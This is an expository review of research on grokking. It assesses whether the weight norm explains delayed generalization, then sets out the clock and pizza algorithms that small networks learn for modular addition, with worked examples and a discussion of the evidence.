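*Omnigrok* links grokking to a fall in the weight norm. The fall may be necessary for grokking, or a low enough norm may be sufficient for any network that fits its training data to generalize. Alternatively, something else may cause grokking, and the fall in the norm may affect only its timing or merely accompany that cause. Researchers have tested these possibilities by removing weight decay, changing the scale of the network's output and holding the norm at chosen values.

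### Grokking while the norm rises

If a network groks while its norm rises, a falling norm isn't necessary for grokking. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) reports two such cases. In one, a two-layer network learned addition modulo 23 from 90 percent of the table, with squared error, plain gradient descent and no weight decay. It fitted the training pairs first and generalized later, and its norm increased. The test was fairly easy, however, because a network could get most of the held-out pairs right by learning that order doesn't matter. There were only 53 held-out pairs, and on average about 86 percent of such pairs have their mirror image (b + a for a + b) in the training set.

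In their other case, which has no such shortcut, the network had to learn a quadratic function of many random inputs, again without weight decay. It also generalized late while its norm rose. This run is a counterexample to a 2025 statement by Boursier and colleagues that, to the best of their knowledge, grokking can't occur in regression without weight decay.

*When Data Falls Short* also reports grokking with no weight decay and a rising norm, but its evidence is weaker. Its transformers generalized without weight decay only when they learned from the output probabilities of a "teacher", a network that had already grokked addition or subtraction with a different modulus. Without a teacher, they failed to generalize within 15,000 steps when trained on 30 percent of the table, and within 30,000 steps when trained on 20 percent. The teacher may have supplied the structure that weight decay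 would otherwise have helped the network find.

Truong and colleagues cite two more counterexamples in their survey of earlier work. Golechha (2024) found grokking on handwritten digits and film reviews at weight norms outside the expected range, even when the norm was rising and there was no weight decay. Notsawo and colleagues (2025) produced grokking with penalties that favour sparse or low-rank weights, and the ordinary norm often grew as their networks generalized.

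In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong and colleagues claim to prove, contrary to the evidence above, that a network trained with weight decay can grok only if its norm is higher after fitting the training data than after generalizing. But the proof assumes that held-out error can stay high only while the norm is above its final value, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Their data also include an exception, because the networks trained with a weight decay of 2 grokked with almost no change in the average norm.

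### Lazy and rich training

Kumar and colleagues explain grokking by a change in how the network learns. In lazy training, the weights move so little that the network behaves like its own linear approximation around the starting weights w₀:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

The gradients ∇f(w₀, x) act as a fixed set of features, and training adjusts only the coefficients that combine them. In rich training, the weights move far enough to change the features.

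The neural tangent kernel describes what a lazy network can learn easily. For two inputs x and x′, it is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(w₀, x) · ∇f(w₀, x′).

When K is large, a training step that raises the output for x also raises it for x′. A lazy network therefore generalizes well if pairs of inputs with a large K have similar answers.

Modular addition is a bad match for this kernel. Before training, a wide network that receives each number as a separate symbol treats two pairs as more similar if they share a number in the same position. But no other pair that starts with 5 or ends with 9 has the same answer as 5 + 9. The network has enough initial features to fit its training set, but it must learn new ones to generalize well from a modest share of the table.

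According to Kumar and colleagues, grokking needs three conditions. The network's initial features must fit the task poorly, the network must start training in the lazy regime, and the training set must be large enough for the network to learn good features but too small for it to generalize with the initial ones.

**Why large weights cause a delay.** If a network's output is multiplied by 100, the weights need to move only about a hundredth as far to change the output by a given amount. The network can then fit its training data before its features have changed much, which is called lazy training. Larger starting weights have a similar effect because they also make the output more sensitive to small relative changes in the weights. Kumar and colleagues found that doubling the starting weights of a two-layer network had about the same effect as quadrupling its output scale. On this account,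 large weights delayed generalization in *Omnigrok* because they made training lazy, not because good solutions must have small norms.

The quadratic task makes this concrete. The target is ½(b · x)², where b is a fixed direction and x has D random coordinates. The network is

f(x) = (s/N) Σ φ(w_i · x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h²,

where s is the output scale, N is the number of hidden units and ε sets how strongly each unit responds to the square of its input. The initial kernel gives linear functions a weight of 1/D but quadratic ones only 2ε²/D². (The paper's main text has ε instead of ε², but its appendix derives the square.) A lazy network therefore needs a number of examples proportional to D² to learn the target, whereas a network that learns features can manage with a number proportional to D. Grokking should occur between these two sizes. In one set of runs, the network failed to generalize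 from 50 examples, grokked with 120 and generalized without a delay with 500.

Two averages over the hidden units determine the test loss: the mean weight vector and the matrix M, the mean of w_i w_iᵀ. The test loss is zero when the mean vector is zero and

M = bbᵀ/(sε).

In a run that grokked, the network began by fitting the data with linear functions, which made the test loss rise. After 1,000 to 2,000 steps, its weight vectors began to line up with b, and the test loss fell.

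The same condition shows why the norm can rise or fall. The sum of M's diagonal entries is the mean squared length of the weight vectors. It starts near D and must end at |b|²/(sε) for the network to generalize perfectly, so the norm must rise if |b|²/(sε) is larger than D and fall if it is smaller. A smaller output scale also requires larger final weights, so the norm at which this network generalizes can vary even for a single task.

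### Removing the delay with the output scale

If laziness causes the delay, changing only the output scale should lengthen or remove it. Kumar and colleagues tested this on the *Omnigrok* digit classifier. They kept its enlarged starting weights and reduced the output scale to 0.0001, and the delay vanished. It also vanished in the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues at an output scale of 0.15. In *Omnigrok*'s student network, reducing the scale removed the delay and increasing it made the delay longer.

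They also tested how weight decay interacts with lazy training. With an output scale of 0.5 and a weight decay of 1, the transformer grokked after a long delay. Raising weight decay to 5 removed the delay, and then raising the output scale to 1.4 brought it back. They argue that weight decay pushes a network out of lazy training. Lazy training requires the weights to move in a coordinated way that keeps the features fixed, and shrinking every weight disturbs this. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari had proved that weight decay changes the kernel at a rate proportional to its strength. The lazy-to-rich account therefore predicts the same inverse relation between delay and weight decay as *Omnigrok* does.

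Kumar and colleagues varied the match between features and task by replacing the labels with patterns taken from the initial kernel, ranked by how easily a lazy network learns them. The network learned the easiest pattern without a delay, grokked the 70th and never generalized on the 100th. In the quadratic task, a worse initial match lengthened the delay but lowered the final test loss, because it forced the network to learn better features.

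The lazy-to-rich explanation fits less well in the setting where grokking was first observed. When Kumar and colleagues compared the one-layer transformer with its linear approximation, the two diverged early in training, long before the network generalized. They concluded that a switch from lazy to rich training is enough to cause grokking but isn't the only possible cause.

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, found the same problem on a wider range of tasks. They measured how well the layers before each network's last layer had organized the inputs, using a quantity called the critical dimension. This is roughly the smallest number of dimensions onto which one can randomly project the internal vectors and still have an even chance of separating the classes with flat boundaries. The critical dimension fell steadily, whereas it should have stayed level until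 grokking began if features were frozen until then. On modular addition, permutations and a parity task, 20 to 80 percent of the total fall on training examples and 5 to 50 percent of the fall on held-out examples came before held-out accuracy began to rise.

During the same period, updates to the last layer favoured the training examples over the held-out ones. Chou and colleagues conclude that the last layer adapts to the training set quickly while the features improve slowly. This rules out a sudden switch from frozen to changing features, but not a milder version of the lazy-to-rich account in which features change too slowly at first.

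Chou and colleagues also question whether the *Omnigrok* result on handwritten digits is the same phenomenon. When they trained a new linear classifier on the network's internal vectors at different points in training, its accuracy dropped during the delay before generalization. Training was damaging the features, so part of the later improvement was recovery. The damage and the delay both disappeared with standard starting weights and a full training set. But they changed both settings together, so the comparison doesn't show which one was responsible.

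### Circuit efficiency

Varma and colleagues (2023) also use the weight norm to explain grokking, but in a different way. As Kumar and colleagues summarize the theory, a network contains two families of circuits (groups of weights that carry out a computation), one that memorizes and one that generalizes. The memorizing circuits are stronger early in training, but the generalizing circuits are more efficient, meaning that they reach the same loss with a smaller norm. Weight decay therefore favours the generalizing circuits, and the network gradually shifts to them.

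The theory also explains why there is a critical amount of data. Memorizing requires a larger squared weight norm with each extra example, but a circuit that adds requires the same norm however large the table is. Suppose that storing one answer takes one unit of squared norm and an addition circuit takes 100. Memorizing 50 training pairs then takes less norm than the circuit, but memorizing 500 takes more. Varma and colleagues predicted and found two new effects near the point where the two norms are equal. In "ungrokking", a network that has generalized loses this ability when training continues on a much smaller dataset. In "semi-grokking", a network generalizes late but only partially. Ungrokking is good evidence for the theory, since slow learning alone doesn't explain why a network would forget a rule it has already learned.

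Kumar and colleagues object that in their runs the generalizing solution had a larger norm than the memorizing one. Efficiency also doesn't obviously explain why a network trained with squared error and no weight decay would switch to the generalizing solution. So efficiency can't be the general cause of grokking. But the norm comparison doesn't show that generalizing circuits are inefficient, because efficiency compares norms at equal loss. Their networks had fitted the training data only imperfectly before they generalized, so the norm may have risen partly because the training loss was still falling.

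### Numerical instability in the softmax

Prieto and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in computer arithmetic. Networks that choose among candidate answers usually turn logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Once a network gets every training answer right, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its logits without changing its answers. With 113 candidates and 32-bit arithmetic, once the right answer's logit exceeds all the others by about 21, the other terms are too small to affect the total. The probability of the right answer then rounds to 1, the loss rounds to zero, and the example almost stops contributing to training. If this happens across the training set, the network stops learning before it can generalize.

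On this account, weight decay helps by keeping the logits small. Prieto and colleagues replaced softmax's exponential with StableMax, a function that grows much more slowly. Softmax gives a logit of 20 a probability 485 million times that of a logit of 0, while StableMax makes it only 21 times as large. With this change, networks could grok without weight decay.

This may explain why some researchers found that grokking required weight decay and others didn't. It can't explain the delay in general, because the networks that Kumar and colleagues trained with squared error had no softmax. Fixing the arithmetic isn't always enough, either. The transformers in *When Data Falls Short* used StableMax, but without weight decay or a teacher they still failed to generalize in the time allowed.

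### Why a lower norm need not mean a lower test loss

Boursier and colleagues proved that a network with very small weight decay drifts towards a lower norm after fitting its data, but whether this drift improves the test loss depends on the task.

A model with two weights shows why. Suppose it predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the only training example has x₁ = x₂ = 1 and the answer 2. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit this example, and (1, 1) has the lowest norm. If training first reaches (2.5, −0.5), weight decay will slowly move the weights to (1, 1). If the true weights are (1, 1), this removes all the test error. If they are (2, 0), the squared distance from the truth rises from 0.5 to 2, so the test error on typical inputs quadruples even though the norm falls.

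Boursier and colleagues chose examples in which favouring a low norm leads to the right solution. In one, a model had to fill in a 20-by-20 table of numbers from half its entries. The complete table had rank 3, meaning that it can be built from three underlying patterns. The model quickly fitted the known entries, but used too many patterns. During the slow drift, all but three of them faded, and the error on the missing entries fell. Lowering the norm helps here because a low norm favours low rank when a table is represented as a product of two matrices.

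Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, works out which part of the norm matters in models that are linear in their weights. Some changes to the weights affect no prediction at all, and others affect predictions only on inputs outside the training set. Weight decay acts on both, but only the second kind can change the test loss. For training with momentum μ (which carries over part of each step into the next), the time for this component to shrink from size A to size B is approximately

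[(1 − μ)/(ηγ)] ln(A/B)

steps, where η is the learning rate and γ the weight decay. The total norm is therefore only a proxy, since much of it may be in directions that have no effect. In Kim's experiment on modular addition, the delay was almost exactly proportional to the factor in square brackets.

The formula also fits the scaling in the weight-decay table from *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*. If that sweep kept the learning rate of 0.03 and momentum of 0.9 that the study used elsewhere for the same networks, the factor in brackets ranges from about 3,300 to 67,000 steps, and the measured delays are 5.8 to 7.6 times as long. This ratio is nearly constant over a twentyfold range of weight decay. But for shrinkage alone to explain the delays, the relevant component would have to shrink by a factor of 330 to 2,000, which seems too much. Something slower, such as the formation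 of new features, probably accounts for part of the delay. Kim excludes both feature learning and grokking without weight decay from the theory.

Other evidence also suggests that a low norm is not sufficient and that the arrangement of the weights matters as well as their size. According to Truong and colleagues, Minegishi and colleagues found that a sparse network taken from a trained one generalized faster than a dense network with the same norm.

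### The weight-decay sweep

Truong and colleagues ran a sweep to test their delay law. All 40 networks with a weight decay between 0.1 and 1 grokked, and none of the 20 at 0.01 or 0.001 did. The runs in the lower range were too short to show whether weak weight decay prevents grokking or only slows it, though the researchers describe that range as a regime without grokking.

Varying the task is a harder test of the law, because the learning rate and weight decay stay the same and only the norms change. As p rose from 53 to 127, the ratio between the norms after fitting and after generalizing got smaller and the delay got shorter, as the law predicts. But the delay fell more than predicted, from 2,086 to 585 steps rather than from 1,679 to 1,004.

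The law fails more clearly for multiplication modulo 97, where the average delay was 3,320 steps, about three and a half times the delay for addition. Truong and colleagues say the law directly predicts this longer delay from the larger norm after fitting, but with their norms it predicts about 1,600 steps for multiplication and 1,300 for addition. They also suggest that multiplication has a richer structure, but it is essentially addition with the symbols renamed.

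### Clamping the norm

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong and colleagues controlled the norm directly. They trained two-layer networks on 40 percent of the addition table modulo 59. When they let the norm change freely, the networks reached 90 percent held-out accuracy at a norm of about 54.6. This value looked like a threshold because it hardly changed when the researchers varied the training fraction, and at a weight decay of 3 it was almost the same over a tenfold range of learning rates.

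They then repeated the runs with the same starting weights and data. After a network had fitted its training set but before it generalized, they began rescaling all its weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of 54.6. If 54.6 were a true threshold, networks held above it would never generalize.

| Norm held at | Multiple of 54.6 | Steps to generalize, learning rate 0.001 | Steps to generalize, learning rate 0.008 |
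|---|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks generalized at every norm, but the median time over 16 runs was much longer at higher norms. No network held at a norm of 71.0 with the lowest learning rate generalized within 20,000 steps. The researchers' earlier report had used the same 20,000-step limit and concluded that a high norm prevents grokking.

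The clamp is also strong evidence that a falling norm isn't necessary for generalization, for a reason the paper doesn't mention. Weight decay shrinks all the weight matrices by the same factor, and the rescaling immediately reverses this. After the clamp began, the networks therefore generalized without a falling norm and with almost no effect from weight decay.

**The exponential law.** Truong and colleagues fitted the time to generalize, T, with

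T ∝ exp(7.6ρ),

where ρ is the norm as a multiple of 54.6. Each increase of 0.1 in ρ roughly doubles the time. In a finer sweep, the law held from 0.85 to 1.25, and above that the time grew more slowly. Networks trained with p = 41, 53 and 71 gave similar exponents.

The exponential form is less certain than the steep increase. An exponential fitted to the first and third rows of the table predicts 4,500 steps for the second row and 40,000 for the last. A power law fitted to the same two rows, with time proportional to about the seventh power of the norm, predicts 4,900 and 33,000. Neither is clearly better over such a narrow range of norms.

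**Brief changes to the norm.** Rescaling the weights once, then training without constraining the norm, changed the time to generalize by at most about 15 percent, because training soon restored the norm. Holding the norm at 54.6 by repeated rescaling caused no delay, so the rescaling itself doesn't delay generalization.

The researchers also claim that no setting of weight decay can reach the slow, high-norm states, which would separate the effect of the norm from that of weak regularization. But in that comparison they tried only weight decays of 1 and above. Elsewhere in the same paper, networks with a weight decay of 0.3 generalized at a norm of about 63, which is in the range they claim is unreachable.

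A larger norm also makes each update smaller relative to the weights, and Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that this relative size, the effective learning rate, is what matters. The table is evidence against that. The norm rises by a factor of 1.5 between the first and last rows, so the relative size of an update falls by about as much, yet grokking takes 19 times as long at the lower learning rate. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortens the time only by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2.

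The output scale is a more serious alternative explanation. These networks multiply three sets of weights together, so raising all the weights by 30 percent roughly doubles the logits. On the lazy-to-rich account, this increase alone would slow feature learning. The clamp changes the norm and the output scale together, so it can't separate the two explanations.

Results with LayerNorm support the output-scale explanation. LayerNorm is a common transformer operation that rescales the vectors inside a network to a standard size, so enlarging the weights before it has little effect on the output. In a one-layer attention network with LayerNorm, the total norm at generalization was no longer consistent. Only the norm of the output layer was, and that layer comes after the last LayerNorm and sets the size of the logits. Holding any one group of weights at a higher norm at most doubled the time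 to generalization. Without LayerNorm, the time again increased steeply with the norm, from a median of 718 steps at 0.85 times the usual norm to 73,966 at 1.15 times.

The weight-decay sweep and the clamping study come from the same small group in Hanoi, so they don't independently confirm each other. In the earlier *Omnigrok* run, holding a transformer's weight norm fixed at a low value nearly removed the delay in generalization, which supports the clamping study's main result.

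### Measures that follow generalization more closely

If the weight norm only accompanies the real cause of grokking, some other quantity should track generalization better. *Deep Grokking* (Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi, 2024) looked for such a quantity in networks of 4, 8 and 12 layers trained on handwritten digits, with starting weights eight times the standard size. When networks of the same depth were trained on different numbers of images, their held-out accuracy rose at different times, but their norms followed almost the same smooth curve.

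Feature rank, the number of independent directions in which a layer's internal vectors vary, did differ between the runs. It began to fall as held-out accuracy began to rise. With 7,000 training images, accuracy in the 12-layer network rose in two stages, and the rank fell, rose and fell again. Neither stage was visible in the norm.

This shows that you can't tell from the norm alone whether a network has generalized. It is weaker evidence against the norm affecting when a network generalizes, because a network could cross a threshold even if its norm changes smoothly, and that threshold could depend on the number of images. Fan and colleagues also didn't change the rank directly, so it too may only be correlated with the cause.

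Liu and Tegmark, who co-wrote *Omnigrok*, soon moved away from the weight-norm explanation. In *Grokking as Compression* (2023), they and Zhong argue that a network generalizes when the function it computes becomes simpler, and that the norm is a poor measure of simplicity. For example, a network with no nonlinear operations can only compute a linear function, however large its weights are.

Their replacement, the linear mapping number, estimates how many different linear functions one would need to reproduce the network's behaviour on a dataset. It builds on the fact that a ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and is exactly linear within each. To extend this to smooth networks, the researchers proceed as follows:

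1. For inputs i and j, move along the straight line from one to the other in 21 evenly spaced points and record the outputs.
2. Measure how close each output is to a straight line, using the squared correlation r², and average over all outputs. The result, L_ij, is 1 if the network is linear between the two inputs and close to 0 if it bends strongly.
3. Collect these values in a matrix, find its eigenvalues, take their absolute values and divide by the total to get shares q_i.
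4. Compute the entropy S = −Σ q_i log₂ q_i. The linear mapping number is 2^S.

If the inputs form three equal groups, with perfect linearity within each group and L_ij = 0 between groups, the result is exactly 3.

They tested the linear mapping number on addition modulo 31, permutations of four objects and bitwise XOR, which compares two five-digit binary numbers digit by digit. The addition network had memorized its training set by step 200 and generalized by step 7,600. Between those steps, the linear mapping number fell steadily and was almost linearly related to the test loss, while the weight norm's relation to the loss was curved and more complicated. The other two tasks gave similar results.

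On XOR, the number rose again after generalization and then fell, with turning points near 15 and 20. The researchers suggest that the network switched between two correct methods, but they did not examine the network's internals to check. Each of the five digits has four possible input pairs, or three if the network treats (0, 1) and (1, 0) as the same case, so the task needs either 20 or 15 separate mappings.

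The evidence is suggestive but limited. The measure followed generalization only when calculated from the first hidden layer. It levelled off soon after memorization when calculated from the embeddings or the second hidden layer. Its meaning also depends on the stage of training, because an untrained network is nearly linear and so counts as simple before it has learned anything. Every network had the same weight decay, so the experiments document the simplification but do not show what causes it.

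### Which claims about the norm survive

Networks can grok without a falling weight norm, as both the regression runs without weight decay and the clamped networks show. A low norm is also not sufficient for grokking, since lowering it helps only on tasks where the low-norm solutions are the ones that generalize.

The claim about timing still holds for networks trained on modular arithmetic with weight decay and without LayerNorm. In these networks, a higher norm makes generalization much slower, and weight decay speeds it up by lowering the norm. The most likely reason is that the norm sets the scale of the output, which controls how soon the network learns new features. Nobody has yet confirmed this by keeping the norm high while reducing the output scale.

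In other settings, the weight norm mostly plays no part in generalization. With LayerNorm, the total norm is a poor predictor of when a network will generalize, although the norm of the output layer still predicts it. In the deep networks trained on digits, the norm fell in the same way whether or not held-out accuracy was rising.

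## The clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition

The weight norm helps to explain when a network generalizes, but not how it adds two numbers afterwards. If the numbers' embeddings lie on a circle, adding the two embeddings in each pair usually gives different points for pairs with the same answer. The clock algorithm adds their angles instead, which brings all pairs with the same answer to the same point. The pizza algorithm uses the fact that the midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre.

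Both algorithms start from a circular embedding. With w = 2πk/p as the angle from each number to the next (not a weight norm), it is

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa).

The decoder receives these coordinates rather than the angle itself. It must compute the direction w(a + b) from the two coordinates of a and the two of b, using only the operations its layers provide.

### The clock

The clock uses the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum:

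cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb,

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

Every term multiplies a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b, so the network needs a way to multiply its inputs. The result is the point on the circle at angle w(a + b). *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) describes this, equivalently, as multiplying two complex numbers of length 1.

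For each candidate answer c, the output layer holds the vector (cos wc, sin wc). The dot product of this vector with the point at angle w(a + b) is the logit:

Q(a, b, c) = cos w(a + b − c).

If p is prime, the logit is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other candidate. Each candidate's logit depends on a and b only through their sum.

Take 8 + 6 modulo 12, with k = 1, so that w is 30 degrees. The number 8 is at 240 degrees, or (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180 degrees, or (−1, 0). The formulas give

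cos w(a + b) = (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5,

sin w(a + b) = (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87.

This point is at 60 degrees, the position of 2. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn past 60, so the algorithm needs no separate step to take the remainder. The logit is 1 for the answer 2, 0.87 for 1 and 3, and −1 for 8.

One circle is enough in principle, but when p is large, the right answer's logit is only slightly higher than those of some wrong answers. With p = 113 and k = 14, the right answer has a logit of 1 and an answer that is off by 8 has a logit of 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn. A second circle with k = 35 gives that wrong answer a logit of −0.99. An answer that is off by 16 has high logits on both circles, 0.99 and 0.96, but a third circle with k = 52 gives it −0.65. The network adds the logits from all its circles, and the right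 answer has the highest total by a clear margin because only it scores 1 on every circle.

### The clock in a trained transformer

Tom Lieberum, one of Neel Nanda's co-authors, noticed that the values inside a small transformer varied periodically with its inputs. Nanda then worked out the network's algorithm from its weights and published it in August 2022 in an online post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. Nanda and colleagues call the algorithm Fourier multiplication, while Zhong and colleagues named it the "clock". In a later review, Nanda argued that the work mattered mainly because it showed that people can reverse-engineer a trained network, and that readers had paid too much attention to the algorithm itself.

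Modulo 113, frequencies k and 113 − k give mirror-image circles, so there are 56 distinct frequencies. In the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely, only six were strong in the embeddings, and the later layers made significant use of five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A weighted sum of the clock formula at these five frequencies explained 95 percent of the variance in the network's logits. Replacing the logits with this sum lowered the held-out loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part of the logits that the formula missed had been raising the loss.

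When they also removed the five key frequencies from the logits, performance fell to chance, whereas removing all the other frequencies reduced the loss by 70 percent. These interventions are stronger evidence than the good fit because they show that the network depends on the key frequencies.

Part of the multiplication happens in the attention layer. The transformer has four attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention mechanism. Each head mixes a vector v_a, computed from the first input, with a vector v_b, computed from the second. If A is the proportion that the head gives to v_a, and v_b gets the rest, then the mixture is

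A v_a + (1 − A) v_b = ½(v_a + v_b) + (A − ½)(v_a − v_b).

In the trained network, A − ½ was very close to a multiple of cos wa − cos wb, apart from a shift of the angles. Since v_a and v_b also contain cos wa and cos wb, the last term includes (cos wa − cos wb)². Expanding this square produces cos wa cos wb, one of the products that the clock algorithm uses.

Only two of the four heads multiplied this way, one for frequency 35 and the other for frequency 52. The other two used opposite proportions and almost identical vectors, so their outputs added up to v_a + v_b, with no products. The products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must therefore come from the MLP layer, the ReLU layer that follows attention.

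The clock algorithm also works for multiplication, because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes it in a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113, where every nonzero number is a power of 3. The network's embeddings were approximately waves in the exponent, so the circles appear only when the numbers are ordered by exponent.

### The pizza

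Zhong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with constant attention to see what happens when attention can't multiply. Constant attention gives both inputs the same fixed weight, so the attention layer can only add their embeddings. They call this network Model A, and a similar one with ordinary attention Model B.

The midpoint of two points on the circle is

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

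The midpoint lies on the line through the centre at angle w(a + b)/2, at a distance of |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the centre. The line depends only on the answer, but the midpoint can be on either side of the centre, and the angle is half the required w(a + b). Doubling the angle solves both problems, because opposite directions differ by 180 degrees, which doubles to a full turn. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc.

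For 8 + 6 modulo 12, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), which is 0.87 from the centre in the direction of 210 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 420 degrees, equivalent to 60 degrees, which is the position of 2. The pair 11 and 3 also adds up to 2. Its midpoint is in the opposite direction, at 30 degrees, and doubling that angle also gives 60 degrees.

A layer of ReLU units can double an angle approximately by using absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The approximation is

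|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

The two sides agree at every multiple of 45 degrees and never differ by more than 0.17. For a midpoint (x, y) at distance r and angle t, this gives the circuit

|x| − |y| ≈ r cos 2t,

(|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 ≈ r sin 2t.

The second line applies the same approximation to axes turned by 45 degrees. For 8 + 6, the circuit gives 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32 and (1.18 − 0.32)/1.41 = 0.61. The point (0.32, 0.61) is at about 63 degrees, so the nearest candidate is still 2, which is at 60 degrees, between 1 at 30 and 3 at 90.

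The circuit's direction can be wrong by up to 3.2 degrees. This is harmless when the numbers are 30 degrees apart, but with p = 59 they are only 6.1 degrees apart, so the largest errors would give a neighbouring answer. Trained networks use better approximations with more terms. In one network without attention, Zhong and colleagues found 44 hidden units working on a single circle, and their combined output closely followed the cosine of twice the angle.

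If the doubling is exact, the pizza's logit is

Q(a, b, c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b − c).

This is the clock's logit multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 8 + 6, the logit is 0.87 for the answer 2 and 0.75 for 1 and 3. The distance is the same for every candidate answer, so it doesn't change their order, but it reduces the gap between them.

Zhong and colleagues also proved that any linear combination of the coordinates that treats the two inputs alike contains a factor of cos(w(a − b)/2). The factor therefore comes from the averaging, not from how the network doubles the angle, so they identify a pizza algorithm by this factor in its output rather than by the details of its circuit.

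### Opposite numbers

On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction. The same is true of 2 and 8, and of 3 and 9, even though the pairs have different sums (8, 10 and 0). The pizza algorithm's extra factor is zero for all these pairs, so every candidate answer gets a logit of zero. The clock algorithm avoids this problem by adding the angles. For 1 and 7, it adds 30 and 210 degrees to get 240, the position of 8.

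When p is an odd prime, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. Modulo 59, the worst pairs on any circle are about 3 degrees short of opposite, and their factor is 0.027. The right answer still scores highest in theory, but by so little that small errors elsewhere in the network can change the result.

Using several circles helps because different pairs of numbers are nearly opposite on each circle. Model A's three main circles had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Two numbers that differ by 10 are almost opposite on the circle with frequency 3, where their factor is 0.027. They are much closer together on the circle with frequency 17, where their factor is 0.93.

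Zhong and colleagues tested single circles by replacing the trained embeddings with a version that kept only two principal components, which they call circle isolation. Model A's accuracy with one circle was 32.8 percent, and it fell to zero for certain values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. Its accuracy was 91.4 percent with the first six principal components, or three circles. Model B's accuracy with one circle didn't depend on a − b, and its accuracy with the first six components was 100 percent.

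Model A also had what Zhong and colleagues call accompanying pizzas. For each main circle, the embeddings contained another circle with twice the frequency. Doubling the frequency doubles the angle between two numbers, so numbers that are nearly opposite on the main circle nearly coincide on the accompanying one. The midpoint on the accompanying circle is

cos w(a − b) · (cos w(a + b), sin w(a + b)).

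This already has the right angle, so no doubling is needed. Taking the dot product with the output vector and reversing the sign gives an extra contribution to the logit:

−cos w(a − b) cos w(a + b − c).

For opposite numbers, cos w(a − b) is −1, so the contribution is the full clock logit. In the 12-hour example, 1 and 7 are both at 60 degrees on the accompanying circle. Because the sign is reversed, the contribution is largest for the candidate opposite 60 degrees on the main circle, which is 8, the right answer.

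The accompanying circle lowers the correct answer's logit when a and b are close together, but the main circle is strongest for those pairs and can offset the reduction. If the accompanying circle has half the weight of the main one, the total factor in front of cos w(a + b − c) stays between 0.5 and 0.75 for every pair, whereas the main circle's factor alone ranges from 0 to 1.

Removing all three accompanying circles from the finished network lowered accuracy only from 100 to 99.7 percent. (The paper doesn't explain why this is so much higher than the 91.4 percent from the first six components. Perhaps the removal left other useful parts of the embeddings in place.) Zhong and colleagues suggest that accompanying pizzas form early to cover the weak pairs, and that weight decay later reduces their role. They found some support for this in another constant-attention run, where removing a circle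 similar to an accompanying pizza after 600 passes through the training data lowered accuracy from 99.7 to 97.9 percent. That is a larger drop than in the finished Model A, but it comes from a single run.

### Identifying the algorithm

Both networks answered every pair correctly, so their accuracy doesn't show which algorithm each one uses. Zhong and colleagues therefore devised two measurements that don't require analyzing each network by hand.

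**Gradient symmetricity** measures whether the network treats its two inputs alike. For a pair (a, b) and a candidate c, the researchers calculate how the logit changes with small changes to E_a, and how it changes with small changes to E_b. Each calculation gives a vector, called a gradient. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, averaged over 100 random choices of a, b and c:

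average of cos(∂Q/∂E_a, ∂Q/∂E_b).

The pizza algorithm depends only on the sum E_a + E_b, so its gradients with respect to the two inputs are identical and its gradient symmetricity, the average cosine similarity between them, is 100 percent. The clock algorithm multiplies the inputs, so the gradient for each input depends on the other input. The angle between its two gradients is w(a − b), and the cosine of that angle averages zero over all pairs.

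**Distance irrelevance** measures whether the logit of the right answer depends on a − b. Let L(a, b) be that logit. The researchers calculate the standard deviation of L among pairs with the same difference d, average this over all d, and divide by the standard deviation over all pairs:

average over d of std(L, given a − b = d) / std(L).

For an exact pizza, L is the same for all pairs with the same difference, so the ratio is 0. For an exact clock, L is the same for every pair, so the ratio is 0/0. The measure works for clocks only because trained networks are imperfect. If the imperfections are unrelated to a − b, the ratio is close to 1.

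| Measurement | Model A (constant attention) | Model B (learned attention) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Both results make Model A the pizza and Model B the clock. (One sentence of the paper reverses these labels, but the rest of the paper is consistent.)

The gradient result for Model A is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network's design almost guarantees a high score. Constant attention adds the two embeddings, and only a shortcut connection, which adds the second embedding once more, distinguishes them afterwards. The high score rules out the clock, but it doesn't show that the network doubles the midpoint's angle. Zhong and colleagues treat distance irrelevance as the better test for the pizza algorithm. Model B's gradient score of 33 percent is well above the zero of a pure clock, so some of its computation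 seems to treat the inputs symmetrically.

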